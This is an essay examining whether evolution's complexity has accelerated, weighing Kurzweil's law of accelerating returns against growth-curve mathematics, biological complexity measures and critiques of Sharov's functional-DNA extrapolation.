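# Accelerating complexity and intelligence in evolution, and whether the trend carries over to engineered systems

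## The argument from accelerating evolution and the terms it needs

The law of accelerating returns is the claim that evolutionary processes speed up because the products of each stage help create the next. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, named the law and applied it to developments from the first cells to the computer chip. He treats natural selection, human culture and technology as one continuous process, with machine intelligence as its next stage. Biologists, historians and forecasters dispute nearly every part of this argument, including the premise that these form a single process.

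Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argues that evolution works by positive feedback, with each stage using the more capable methods produced by the last. As a result, he argues, "the rate of progress of an evolutionary process increases exponentially over time". He counts both biological evolution and technology as evolutionary processes, and sees technology as an outgrowth and continuation of biological evolution. Much of his support is a list of how long major steps took. The earliest, such as primitive cells, took billions of years. During the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal body plans a little over 500 million years ago, major steps took tens of millions of years. *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands of years, the first tools tens of thousands, and a major new technology now takes a few years.

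The argument comes apart into five premises:

1. Complexity has risen over the history of life.
2. It has risen at a growing rate.
3. The cause is that each stage's products speed the next.
4. Intelligence, culture and technology continue the same process.
5. Non-biological intelligence, meaning intelligence that runs on engineered hardware, removes the limits that would otherwise slow the process.

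Kurzweil calls the quantity that rises "order" rather than complexity. In a later restatement, *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, he defines order as information that fits a purpose, which for living things is survival. Order can increase while complexity decreases, because a simpler design can fit its purpose better, but he thinks the two generally rise together. His definition gives no unit for comparing the order of a bacterium with that of a bird, so most of the evidence concerns complexity.

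Kurzweil illustrates the feedback in premise 3 with examples from biology and technology. DNA gave life a protected record from which to start further experiments, the Cambrian body plans let organs such as the brain evolve faster, and engineers now design computers on computers. Critics of exponential forecasts cite the rabbits in Australia, whose numbers grew rapidly until food and space ran short. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on its own accumulated order and the variety of its surroundings, and that neither runs out the way food and space do. He accepts that matter and energy can support only a limited amount of computation, but does not expect computation to reach that limit this century.

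Premise 5 is about machines. Kurzweil estimates that all living humans together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, and he expects that figure to barely change. Machines are faster than neurons and can share what they learn, whereas a person who has learned French cannot copy the skill to someone else. In 2001 he therefore expected the mach
total to exceed the human total before 2030.

These premises can fail separately. Complexity could have risen at a steady pace, or it could have sped up for reasons other than feedback, such as a change in the ocean's oxygen content. In the second case, the past would be a poor guide to what machines will do. Even if the evolutionary argument failed, AI would not necessarily develop slowly, because there is a separate argument for rapid progress. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual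 task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that long historical records can probably neither support nor refute that idea.

### Origins and rivals

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea of accelerating progress to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to thought itself and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The word "singularity" was introduced in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician. In a single sentence, without dates or a formula, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed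 to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

The best-known picture of this acceleration is the astronomer Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, from *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), which compresses the age of the universe into a single year. *The Cosmic Timeline* gives the book's dates as 1 May for the formation of the Milky Way and 9 September for the solar system. Written history takes up roughly the last dozen seconds of 31 December. Sagan's calendar was a teaching aid, but forecasters later used its entries as data.

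Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the singularity to superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought that von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress. Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Animals, he wrote, often solve problems no faster than natural selection does, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. By this analogy, machines that ran such trials even faster would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals.

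In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the largest nervous systems since the Cambrian with the memory of large computers since about 1940. He found that computers advanced as much in a decade as nervous systems did in roughly a hundred million years, or about ten million times as fast. Moravec concedes that equating one bit with one neuron is arbitrary, but a different conversion rate would not change the ratio of speeds.

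Some writers accept that change did accelerate but hold that it is now levelling off. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2025) argues that the complexity each major event adds to the human world follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks in our own time. Andrey Korotayev, who builds mathematical models of long-run history, explains the past growth of world population by a feedback between people and technology. Mathematically, that growth tends to infinity, but Sandberg notes that the actual population has departed from such a curve since 1970.

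Others deny that there is a general law. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held that the most complex organisms became more complex only because life began near the simplest possible form and had room to spread only toward greater complexity. The biologist Daniel McShea developed tests for whether anything else contributes to the trend. Despite his enthusiasm, Moravec accepts much of Gould's account. He writes that new designs are as likely to be simpler as more complex, and that the rise is mostly in the upper limit.

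### Three curves that start out alike

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period of equal length. Its formula is X(t) = X₀·e^(rt), where X₀ is the starting value and r is the growth rate. The doubling time is constant at about 0.69/r, so a quantity growing at 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years.

Hyperbolic growth follows X(t) = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T a fixed date. The growth rate is 1/(T − t), so it rises as t approaches T, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit in before T, and at T the formula becomes infinite. T is a singularity in the mathematical sense and need not correspond to anything in the world. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and, in the title of their paper, gave the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026 (cited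 in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, 2012). World population stopped following that hyperbola around 1970.

Logistic growth follows an S-curve with a ceiling K. Its formula is X(t) = K/(1 + e^(−a(t − m))), where a sets the steepness and m is the date at which the curve reaches half the ceiling. Growth is nearly exponential while X is far below K. The yearly increase is largest at the halfway point and then shrinks towards zero.

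All three quantities in the table start at 100 and initially grow at 2 percent a year. The hyperbola becomes infinite at year 50, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000. The growth rate at each date is in brackets.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (2.0%) | 100 (2.0%) | 100 (2.0%) |
| 10 | 122 (2.0%) | 125 (2.5%) | 122 (2.0%) |
| 20 | 149 (2.0%) | 167 (3.3%) | 148 (1.9%) |
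| 30 | 182 (2.0%) | 250 (5.0%) | 178 (1.8%) |
| 40 | 223 (2.0%) | 500 (10%) | 213 (1.7%) |
| 49 | 266 (2.0%) | 5,000 (100%) | 248 (1.7%) |
| 100 | 739 (2.0%) | no value | 506 (1.1%) |
| 200 | 5,460 (2.0%) | no value | 904 (0.2%) |

After ten years the three lie within 3 percent of one another, a smaller gap than most historical data could resolve. A straight line would also fit, since adding 2 a year gives 120. Kurzweil argues against his critics that an exponential looks straight over a brief span, so people expect the present pace to continue. But over a longer span, an exponential is just as hard to tell from a logistic curve. The two differ by less than 5 percent at year 40 and by a factor of six at year 200.

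Estimating an S-curve's ceiling from its rising part is risky. Fisher and Severini recall that Modis fitted an S-curve to early internet adoption and in 2005 expected use to settle at around 72 percent; US use has since passed 90 percent. The long dispute between Kurzweil and Modis involves the same difficulty. Kurzweil agrees that every single technology follows an S-curve, but he thinks a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, so the cascade as a whole stays exponential. He has described the disagreement as one about how long the levelling off will take, which cannot be determined from the early part of a curve.

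### What counts as acceleration

In everyday speech, exponential growth counts as accelerating because the yearly additions get larger. The exponential quantity in the table gains 2 in its first year and almost 15 in its hundredth. But its percentage growth and doubling time stay constant, as they do for savings at fixed interest. In the strict sense, growth accelerates only if its doubling time shortens, so exponential growth does not accelerate. It also has no take-off point, since the place where the curve seems to turn upward depends on the chart's height.

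Kurzweil claims both plain exponential growth and something faster. His best-known forecast, that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, needs only the plain kind. He has the rate of progress doubling every decade. Ten years at twice the starting rate, ten at four times, ten at eight times and so on add up to 20,460 years by the end of the century. (If the rate rose smoothly instead of in steps, the total would be about 14,800.)

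He calls the faster kind "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so growth accelerates in the strict sense without becoming infinite at any finite date. His main example is computing power per dollar, whose doubling time he says fell from three years to one during the twentieth century.

His derivation contains a slip. He assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by spending on computing, and that spending grows exponentially. Those assumptions produce a double exponential, but the formula he prints simplifies to an exponential with t² in the exponent, whose growth rate rises by only a fixed amount each year. The assumption about spending is a more serious problem. Sandberg asks why spending should grow independently of knowledge when growing knowledge makes the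 whole economy richer. If spending responds to knowledge, the model reaches infinity at a finite date.

A more general equation that Sandberg discusses shows how much the result depends on such choices. In it, knowledge X grows at the rate g·X^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to create more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. If φ is between 0 and 1, each advance still helps the next, but percentage growth falls over time. Premise 3 asserts only that feedback exists, which does not establish the growing rate in premise 2 unless the feedback is strong enough. In an exchange that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found an exponent above 1 hard to justify, so his Singularity is a period of change too fast for unaided humans to follow, but with growth rates that stay finite.

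### Logarithmic scales

Quantities that grow a millionfold are hard to show on an ordinary chart, so authors in this field use logarithmic ones. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows years on an ordinary scale. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Strict acceleration bends the line upward, while a logistic curve starts straight and then levels off.

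Such charts also make errors look small. If the axis covers ten orders of magnitude, a value wrong by a factor of two is off by only 3 percent of the chart's height.

Charts of deep history often put time on a logarithmic scale as well, counting backwards from the present. The period from a billion to a hundred million years ago then takes up as much room as the period from a hundred to ten years ago, and the present never appears, because zero has no logarithm. On these axes, exponential growth flattens out towards the present instead of forming a straight line. A hyperbola does form a straight line if it reaches infinity at the date from which time is counted back.

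### Evidence for each premise

Each of the argument's five premises has a measurable part, so it seems hasty to treat the argument as largely philosophical, which is how Fisher and Severini regard disputes over the long-run path of technology.

Biologists can show that complexity has risen by counting features of living and fossil organisms, such as the number of cell types or the amount of working DNA, under a rule they fix beforehand. To show that the rate of increase has also grown, they need dates accurate enough to compare one doubling time with the next. Brain sizes can serve as the measure for intelligence. Lists of great events are weaker evidence because the people who compile them choose which events to include.

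A rising curve cannot prove that feedback caused the rise. Showing that it did requires cases in which an innovation such as sex or a new body plan measurably changed the speed of later evolution, and a test of whether lineages tend toward greater complexity or intelligence at all. For the step from biology to culture, the relevant evidence is the record of tools, knowledge and population, and whether culture builds on itself by a mechanism that genes share. The physical and engineering limits on brains and machines are signal speed, energy, memory and the resources needed to copy a skill. Progress in computing can also be compared with the research effort that each improvement took.

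## Measures of complexity and how fast it has risen in living things

Kurzweil's "order" has no unit, so testing whether life has grown more complex, and at an increasing rate, requires something biologists can count, and they disagree on what to count. In 1991 McShea complained that his colleagues were certain complexity had risen but had hardly tested it. Veit, Gascoigne and Salguero-Gómez (2025), in *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory*, find that the shift to measurement McShea asked for has not happened. Existing measures rank the same organisms differently, and only some can yield a doubling time.

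### Parts and levels

The most familiar measure of complexity is the number of kinds of parts, usually cell types. A bacterium has one cell type and a human has more than a hundred (Craig, Kumar and Hedges, 2023, *The origin of eukaryotes and rise in complexity were synchronous with the rise in oxygen*). The count depends on how finely anatomists divide cells into types, and they have studied human tissue much more closely than sponges.

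The number of parts is only one of the things people mean by complexity. Rock and Wills (2025), in *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems in multivariate 'complexity space'*, separate it from how much the parts differ and how irregularly the differences are arranged. Suppose an animal has ten body segments of four types, A to D. The order ABABABABCD has a short description ("AB four times, then C, D"), but ABDCBDAABD has no long repeating pattern, so an animal with the second order counts as more complex. These properties can evolve separately. Mammal skeletons changed mainly because the same bones came to differ more from one another, while mammal brains changed mainly in the number and wiring of their cells. Rock and Wills conclude that no single index could describe both, so they plot organisms on three axes. This is probably the most accurate way to treat body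 plans, but it doesn't give a single rate of growth in complexity.

Living things can be ranked more simply by how many levels of organisms are nested within them. A bacterium is a single cell. A eukaryotic cell, the type found in animals, plants and fungi, contains the descendants of bacteria that once lived on their own. An animal consists of many such cells, and an ant colony consists of many animals. The highest level reached has clearly risen over the history of life, but there are only about three steps in some four billion years, too few to calculate a doubling time. The ranking is also crude, since it places a colony of sea squirts above a blue whale.

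Lineages can also lose complexity. Tapeworms, for example, have no gut, although their ancestors had one. Researchers measuring complexity therefore can't assume that a species is complex because it appeared late. Whether losses are as common as gains matters for explaining what causes the trend.

Veit and colleagues suggest instead counting the routes by which an organism can divide its life between growth, survival and reproduction, weighted by how much each route contributes to leaving offspring. The jellyfish *Turritopsis dohrnii* scores higher on this measure than the many salmon that breed once and die, despite its much simpler body, because it can reproduce sexually or asexually and can return from maturity to an immature stage. Life histories can also become simpler, as when annual plants evolve from perennials. The proposal has not yet produced a history of life's complexity, and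 fossils preserve little of the information that would require.

Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, measured complexity from shape instead of a list of parts. They reduced 944 specimens, from bacteria to trees, to silhouettes and branching outlines, then measured how densely and evenly each filled its space. Living things occupied about 0.04 percent of the range covered by 15,389 artificial shapes, and the most uneven shapes had no living counterpart. Their work also exposes a problem with measures borrowed from information theory, which score randomness highest, so that a dense, irregular bacterial mat would count as extremely complex. Dera and colleagues prefer a measure that peaks somewhere between perfect order and perfect disorder. Because all their specimens are modern, the result describes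 the limits of life's shapes but not how fast life reached them.

### Working DNA

Genome length can be measured in base pairs, the rungs of the DNA ladder, in every organism, but it is a poor measure of complexity. Some single-celled organisms carry several orders of magnitude more DNA than a human cell, a mismatch that biologists call the C-value paradox. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) explain this partly by noting that much DNA consists of repeats and that a large cell, such as an amoeba, needs many copies of the same chromosome to make enough RNA. They therefore count only DNA that is functional and non-redundant, which means it does something for the organism and is not a spare copy. The physicist and biologist Chris Adami and colleagues had proposed this definition in 2000.

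The definition removes the amoeba's advantage, but it requires knowing which DNA is functional. *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (Sharov, 2006) estimates this for mammals, whose genomes have about 3.2 billion base pairs. Of these, 5 percent are nearly the same in mice, rats and humans and so must be useful, and another 7 to 15 percent might be. Transposons, which are pieces of mobile DNA, would disrupt a working region if they landed in it, and long stretches without them make up 12 to 20 percent of the genome. Sharov settled on 15 percent, or 480 million base pairs. The ENCODE project, which catalogued biochemical activity in human DNA, later reported functions for 80 percent of the noncoding part, though many biologists think its standard for "function" was too loose. The range from 5 to 80 percent is a factor of 16, or four doublings, which take 1.5 billion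 years at the growth rate that Sharov and Gordon report.

Simplified parasites are also hard to interpret, because they can lose genes whose work the host does for them. *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that infects people, has a genome of about 500,000 base pairs. *Encephalitozoon cuniculi*, a single-celled relative of fungi that lives inside animal cells, has 2.9 million, the smallest eukaryotic genome Sharov could find. A low score describes the parasite fairly, but it would mislead anyone who took the parasite for a surviving early cell.

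### Functional information

Functional information measures how rare a working arrangement is among all the possible ones. It is defined as I = −log₂ F, where F is the fraction of possible arrangements that perform a given function at least as well as the one in question. If one in a million RNA sequences of a certain length binds a target molecule that well, F is one millionth and the functional information is about 20 bits. A sequence that binds more strongly scores higher because fewer sequences match it. Repeating DNA adds nothing unless the repeats improve the function, so the amoeba's extra DNA does not raise its score by itself. A parasite's score depends on the function chosen, since it may live very well inside a host but be unable to live anywhere else.

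In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), Wong, Cleland, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues propose as a law of nature that functional information increases over time in any system that generates many arrangements and keeps some in preference to others. They apply the law to life, to stars, which build heavier atoms out of lighter ones, and to minerals, of which more than 5,900 kinds are now known on Earth. For minerals, they count persistence as the function.

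Experimenters can estimate F for short molecules by testing large random samples, but they cannot do this for organisms. Even the small genome of *Mycoplasma* is one of roughly 10 to the power of 301,000 possible sequences of its length, and nobody knows what fraction of them would make a living cell. The proposed law also predicts that functional information will rise, but not how fast. Wong and colleagues accept that evolution can slow or stop, for instance when a planet freezes. *Reply to Root-Bernstein* (2024) adds that rising complexity is compatible with simple things remaining everywhere. The law would hold whether the rise in functional information accelerated or was quick at first and then ever slower.

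### Energy flow per unit mass

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures the complexity of everything from galaxies to computers by the energy that flows through each gram of a system each second, which is power divided by mass. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (Chaisson 2014) lists values for societies and machines, and its companion paper, *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, covers galaxies, stars and organisms. The table converts their figures to watts per kilogram and adds a human brain, which uses about 20 watts and weighs about 1.4 kilograms.

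| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants | 0.1–1 |
| Animals | 0.3–10 |
| Human brain | 14 |
| ENIAC computer, 1940s | 6 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer, 1970s | 32 |
| Desktop computer, 1990 | 20 |
| MacBook laptop | 28 |
| iPhone 4 | 30 |
| Present-day society, average | 50 |
| Commercial airliner | 1,000 |

The order from galaxies to animals looks sensible, and a gram of leaf handles far more energy than a gram of the Sun. The measure breaks down among machines, where a laptop scores twice as high as a brain and an airliner about seventy times as high. Chaisson accepts this and calls the quantity a measure of complexity, not necessarily of intelligence. But it does not track complexity within computing either. By his own account, the phone is about 100 times as fast as an old Cray supercomputer, yet the two score almost the same. Making a chip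 do the same work with less power lowers its score. A one-kilogram electric kettle drawing 2,000 watts would rank above the airliner.

Chaisson's figures for human societies do accelerate in the strict sense. They put australopithecines, the upright apes of three million years ago, at 2 watts per kilogram, hunter-gatherers at 4, early farmers at 10, industrial societies of 200 years ago at 30 and the present world average at 50. The implied doubling times are about 2.7 million years, 220,000 years, 6,000 years and 270 years. (Chaisson calls the straight line these values form exponential growth, which it cannot be, since both axes of his chart are logarithmic.)

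Part of the rise comes from Chaisson's choice of which mass to divide by. For a car or a computer, he divides the machine's power by the machine's mass. For a society, he divides the power of all its vehicles, factories and appliances by the mass of its people alone, as his figure of 2.6 kilowatts per person shows. Human energy use per head has risen greatly, but including the mass of the machines would make the later values much smaller. Even a consistent calculation would measure how much energy people command, not whether anything had become more intricate.

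### Five points and a straight line

Of these measures, the amount of functional DNA has produced the most direct estimate of a growth rate over the whole history of life. Sharov took the date when each of five groups of organisms appeared and the amount of functional DNA in a living representative of each. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that amount against date. The last column of the table is calculated from his figures, using the midpoint of his range as the date for eukaryotes.

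| Group | Million years ago | Functional DNA (base pairs) | Doubling time since the group above (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea) | 3,500 | 500,000 | |
| Eukaryotes | 2,050 | 2.9 million | 570 |
| Worms | 1,000 | 73 million | 230 |
| Fish | 500 | 133 million | 570 |
| Mammals | 125 | 480 million | 200 |

Sharov's line is log₁₀ y = 8.64 + 0.89x, where y is the number of base pairs and x is time in billions of years, negative for the past. This means functional DNA grew 7.8-fold every billion years. Sharov and Gordon reuse the analysis and give a doubling time of 376 million years, although the equation implies about 340 million. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. When Sharov shifted the two oldest points within limits he considered reasonable, growth ranged from 4.6-fold to 15.3-fold per billion years.

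A straight line on this scale means a constant doubling time, so even if every figure is right, the growth of functional DNA did not accelerate in the strict sense. The doubling times for the separate intervals fall, rise and fall again, so they do not show steady acceleration either. If the record is split at the worms, the doubling time is about 350 million years before them and 320 million after, a difference far too small for five points to establish.

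Sharov and Gordon suspect that growth was slightly faster than exponential. They calculate that genome size took 1,080 million years to double in archaea and 756 million in bacteria, much longer than in the lineage leading to mammals, so the arrival of eukaryotes may have raised the rate. These figures come from comparing the largest known genome in each group, 5 million base pairs for archaea and 13 million for bacteria, with an assumed start at 500,000. They show that some lineages grew more than others, but they would be the same whether the largest genomes grew steadily or reached their present size three billion years ago and stayed there.

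Sharov's choice of lineages also affected the line. He wanted to follow the organisms that had best overcome the limits on genome growth, so he left out plants, whose functional genomes are harder to estimate and grew more slowly. The thale cress, a small flowering plant, has about a third as much functional DNA as a mammal, although by his dates flowering plants and mammals appeared at about the same time. For the two oldest points, he used the smallest genomes among living members of each group, all from organisms that live on or in others. He chose them because small starting genomes need less time to evolve, which makes his estimate of life's age more cautious. But these choices make an upward slope hard to avoid, because the oldest points are the smallest genomes in their groups and the youngest point comes from the group whose genomes grew most.

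### The first 500 million years

The analysis became famous because its line, extended backwards, reaches a single base pair 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. The Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, so Sharov and Gordon conclude that life began elsewhere and arrived here as dormant microbes, an idea called panspermia.

The argument is clearer if we suppose the opposite, that life began on Earth with one base pair and had a genome of 500,000 within 500 million years. Nineteen doublings turn 1 into 524,288, so the genome would have doubled about every 26 million years. Growing from there to the 480 million base pairs of mammals took only ten more doublings over 3.4 billion years, or about 340 million years each. The doubling time would therefore have become thirteen times as long, a severe deceleration in the strict sense, and this would have happened near the beginning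 of life's history.

On the same assumptions, however, the amount added rose from about 1,000 base pairs per million years in early life to about 140,000 in later life.

Sharov and Gordon find a fast early rise in complexity hard to believe. They argue that each new function takes a long period of trial and error, and that most changes would have killed the first living things, because these could not copy themselves accurately and had no metabolism to supply their building blocks. Complexity should therefore have grown more slowly at first than it did later. If so, life is older than 9.7 billion years, and they accept that it may have begun nearly as early as the universe, which they date to 13.75 billion years ago.

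Eugene Koonin, an evolutionary biologist who reviewed Sharov's paper, argues in comments published with it that complexity rose in bursts separated by long pauses. Fossils and chemical traces suggest that microbes much like modern ones existed about 3.5 billion years ago, and Koonin sees no evidence that the largest prokaryotic genomes have grown since. In his view, complexity rose explosively at first, levelled off, and rose sharply again when eukaryotes arose. He calls the assumption of one constant rate "ultra-uniformitarianism". Sharov replied that there was no evidence for the bursts either. That is fair for genome measurements, since no genome survives from that period, but the constant rate is still an assumption, and Sharov's line implies an ancient origin of life only if that assumption holds.

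Adami, whose definition of complexity Sharov had adopted, was harsher: "This paper is an example of how not to analyze data." He wrote that his own marathon times also fell along a straight line, but that he was not foolish enough to use it to predict when he would break the world record. He also objected to the starting point, arguing that life could not have begun with a few nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, and must have begun with a jump from nothing to some minimum size.

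That jump would have to produce a genome of about 180,000 base pairs for it to reach 500,000 in 500 million years at the later, slower rate, which is absurd for a chance assembly. With a start at 100 base pairs, the doubling time is 41 million years, and with 10,000 it is only 89 million. A larger first step therefore reduces the deceleration but does not remove it. Arcady Mushegian, another reviewer, pointed out that reconstructions of the last common ancestor of all living things give it 600 to 1,000 genes, probably more than Sharov's starting genome could hold, so early growth would have had to be even faster.

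On this measure, either the doubling time has stayed roughly constant and life began before the Earth existed, or life began on Earth and the doubling time became much longer. A slowdown is easier to believe than that life travelled here from another star. Copying a gene by accident is quick, the first cells had little competition, and a rate measured on worms and mammals is weak evidence about chemistry in a pool or a vent. As a test, Sharov proposed looking for bacteria with our genetic code elsewhere in the solar system. Finding them wouldn't settle the question, because impacts can throw rocks from one planet to another and the microbes might have come from Earth.

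### Errors in the dates

In *Earth before life*, Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014) accepted Sharov's data for the sake of argument and checked the statistics. An ordinary fitted line treats the dates as exact, but errors in the dates scatter the points sideways and flatten the line. A flatter line reaches one base pair further back in time, so the fit makes life look too old.

They correct the slope by multiplying it by λ = 1 + σ_w²/σ_b², where σ_w is the typical error in a date and σ_b is the spread of the true dates. The date for mammals is uncertain by about 100 million years, and the date at which prokaryotes reached 500,000 base pairs by perhaps a billion. With a rough average error of 500 million years and a spread of 1.36 billion, λ is about 1.14. This correction moves the best estimate for the origin of life from 9.5 to 8.5 billion years ago. The 95 percent prediction interval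 now extends to 4.5 billion years ago, so the data no longer rule out an origin on Earth.

The correction does not make an origin on Earth the best fit. That would require a λ of 2.7, which corresponds to a typical dating error of nearly 1.8 billion years, half the length of the record. Marzban and colleagues warn against treating the middle of their band as more likely than its edges. Yuri Wolf, who reviewed the paper, wanted a full comparison of the two ages, but they did not supply one. Their analysis also assumes a constant rate. It estimates how precisely five points determine that rate, but does not address Koonin's objection that the rate was never constant.

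### The same line under two names

David Juckett, a pharmacologist, has since repeated the exercise with more kinds of data in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends* (Juckett, 2026). He extends seven trends backwards until each reaches something very simple, such as a strand of 100 nucleotides or a chain of 33 amino acids. The slopes measure growth in powers of ten per billion years.

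| Feature | Slope | Date reached (billion years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| DNA length | 0.89 | 8.4 |
| Number of genes | 0.78 | 7.2 |
| Binding sites between proteins | 0.81 | 8.5 |
| Energy needed to build a cell | 1.22 | 8.3 |
| Cell volume | 1.32 | 8.5 |
| Cell volume divided by the cell's doubling time | 0.93 | 10.5 |
| Molecular complexity of the genome | 0.84 | 8.8 |

The dates average 8.6 billion years. The slopes correspond to doubling times between about 230 and 390 million years, close to Sharov's.

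Sharov and Gordon call such a line exponential growth, while Juckett calls the same line linear growth, because they measure complexity differently. Suppose a genome grows from 1 million base pairs to 10 million and then to 100 million in equal stretches of time. Sharov and Gordon use the number of base pairs as the complexity, which rises tenfold in each stretch. Juckett uses the logarithm, which in base 10 rises by one unit in each stretch, from 6 to 7 to 8. He assumes that a change in a feature adds complexity in proportion to the size of the change relative to the feature's current size, or dC/dt ∝ (1/x)·dx/dt, where x is the feature and C its complexity. Integrating gives C = a·ln x + b.

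Using logarithms has some merit. Adding one gene to a set of ten probably matters more than adding one to a set of twenty thousand. Logarithms also have no units, so Juckett can add up features as different as gene number and cell volume. But the choice of definition determines whether complexity appears to have grown exponentially or at a steady rate. The doubling time avoids this problem because it is a property of the feature itself and stays constant under either definition.

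Juckett describes the work as speculative. The agreement among his seven dates is weaker support than it looks, because the trends share data and assumptions. Three of them concern the length or content of DNA, and two use the same cell volumes. He had no independent time axis for genes and protein binding, so he placed a "time ruler" along the data and fixed it by hand at the present, the rise of eukaryotes and the simplest cells. The energy trend rests on four data points.

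Juckett also uses total DNA, which the amoebae show to be a poor measure of complexity, although he averages over nearly 26,000 genome records. After finding that gene number rises much more slowly with total DNA in eukaryotes than in prokaryotes, he added the logarithm of the number of cell types, which restored the steeper slope. He interprets this as complexity moving from genes to bodies. He may be right, but this kind of adjustment can keep a trend line straight regardless of the data.

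A deeper problem is that Sharov and Juckett both measure living species and plot them at ancient dates. Juckett explicitly assumes that an organism alive today has essentially the complexity its group had when it first appeared. He represents the common ancestor of all life with JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers simplified in the laboratory, and takes his vertebrate cell volume from HeLa, a line of human cancer cells. But living bacteria have had as long to evolve as living mammals. If early bacteria were simpler than modern ones, complexity rose faster and life is younger than the extrapolation suggests. If parasites and laboratory cells have lost much of what the first cells had, the error is in the opposite direction.

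### Rises in steps

Craig and colleagues tried to infer the complexity of ancestral species rather than using living species as proxies. They started with an evolutionary tree of over 137,000 species, assembled from more than 4,000 published studies. For as many living taxonomic families as they could, they recorded the number of cell types, number of genes and genome size. They then used a statistical model to estimate these values at each branching point in the tree, and combined the three measures into one index on a logarithmic scale.

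The index rises sharply at the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes, which the paper dates to about 1.65 billion years ago, and rises a second time late in the Proterozoic, the eon that ended about 540 million years ago. All three measures show the first jump. From then on, according to the paper, eukaryotes drive the increase in maximum complexity. A straight line from bacteria to mammals would average over these steps, and five points are too few to show them.

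This kind of model estimates an ancestor largely by averaging over its living descendants, so it will miss any change that all the descendants made in parallel. It also can't reconstruct what happened along a stretch of the tree from which no side branch survives. The first eukaryotes arose when one microbe took another inside it, and the lineages between that event and the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes have died out. The apparent jump in complexity could therefore have been a gradual rise over hundreds of millions of years. Craig and colleagues also had no complexity data for many groups, took their cell-type counts from broad categories, and used total genome size, which they admit is not ideal because duplicated and noncoding DNA inflate it. The jump at the eukaryotes is still more convincing than any doubling time in this field, because bacteria and eukaryotic cells differ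 greatly on almost every measure.

Body size shows a similar pattern. Payne and colleagues found in 2009 that the size of the largest organisms rose mainly in two steps, the first with eukaryotic cells and the second with multicellular bodies. Size and complexity can change separately, and lineages such as the pygmy marmoset's have shrunk without becoming primitive. But researchers can measure size directly from fossils, so this evidence does not depend on treating living species as stand-ins for their ancestors.

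Oxygen also rose in two stages, and Craig and colleagues think it set the timing. The first stage, the Great Oxidation Event, lasted from about 2.43 to 2.22 billion years ago. They place the origin of eukaryotes between 2.2 and 1.5 billion years ago, most probably between 2.0 and 1.8 billion. Other researchers have dated the common ancestor of living eukaryotes to as late as 0.9 to 1.2 billion years ago, which would put the supposed effect a billion years after the rise in oxygen. Craig and colleagues reply that the common ancestor gives only the latest possible date for the origin, and that some of the younger estimates relied on a maximum age for animals that is now in doubt because of a possible 890-million-year-old sponge. Oxygen lets cells get far more energy from food, so a causal link is plausible, but two coinciding steps are weak evidence for one.

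The review *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans* argues that oxygen played a more modest part. After oxygen first rose, the oceans remained mostly without it, and evolutionary innovation stayed limited even though eukaryotes had appeared. On this view, oxygen made more innovations possible, but they appeared late and unevenly. An experiment reported in *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* found that a little oxygen can even hold back the evolution of larger bodies. Over about 800 generations, simple multicellular organisms evolved larger bodies both when they could not use oxygen at all and when they had plenty of it. With a little oxygen they stayed small, because the gas could not reach the cells in the middle of a large body and smaller organisms grew faster.

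## Whether evolution pushes complexity upward

The first eukaryotes were more complex than any earlier organism, but this doesn't show that living things in general were becoming more complex, or that anything was pushing them that way. In *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, McShea (1996) distinguishes three kinds of change. Complexity can increase within a single lineage, as it did in the brains of human ancestors between *Homo habilis* and *Homo sapiens*. The average complexity of a whole group can rise. The maximum can also rise, meaning the complexity of the most complex species alive at each date. If one bacterial lineage gave rise to elephants while all the others stayed as they were, the maximum would rise greatly but the average would hardly change.

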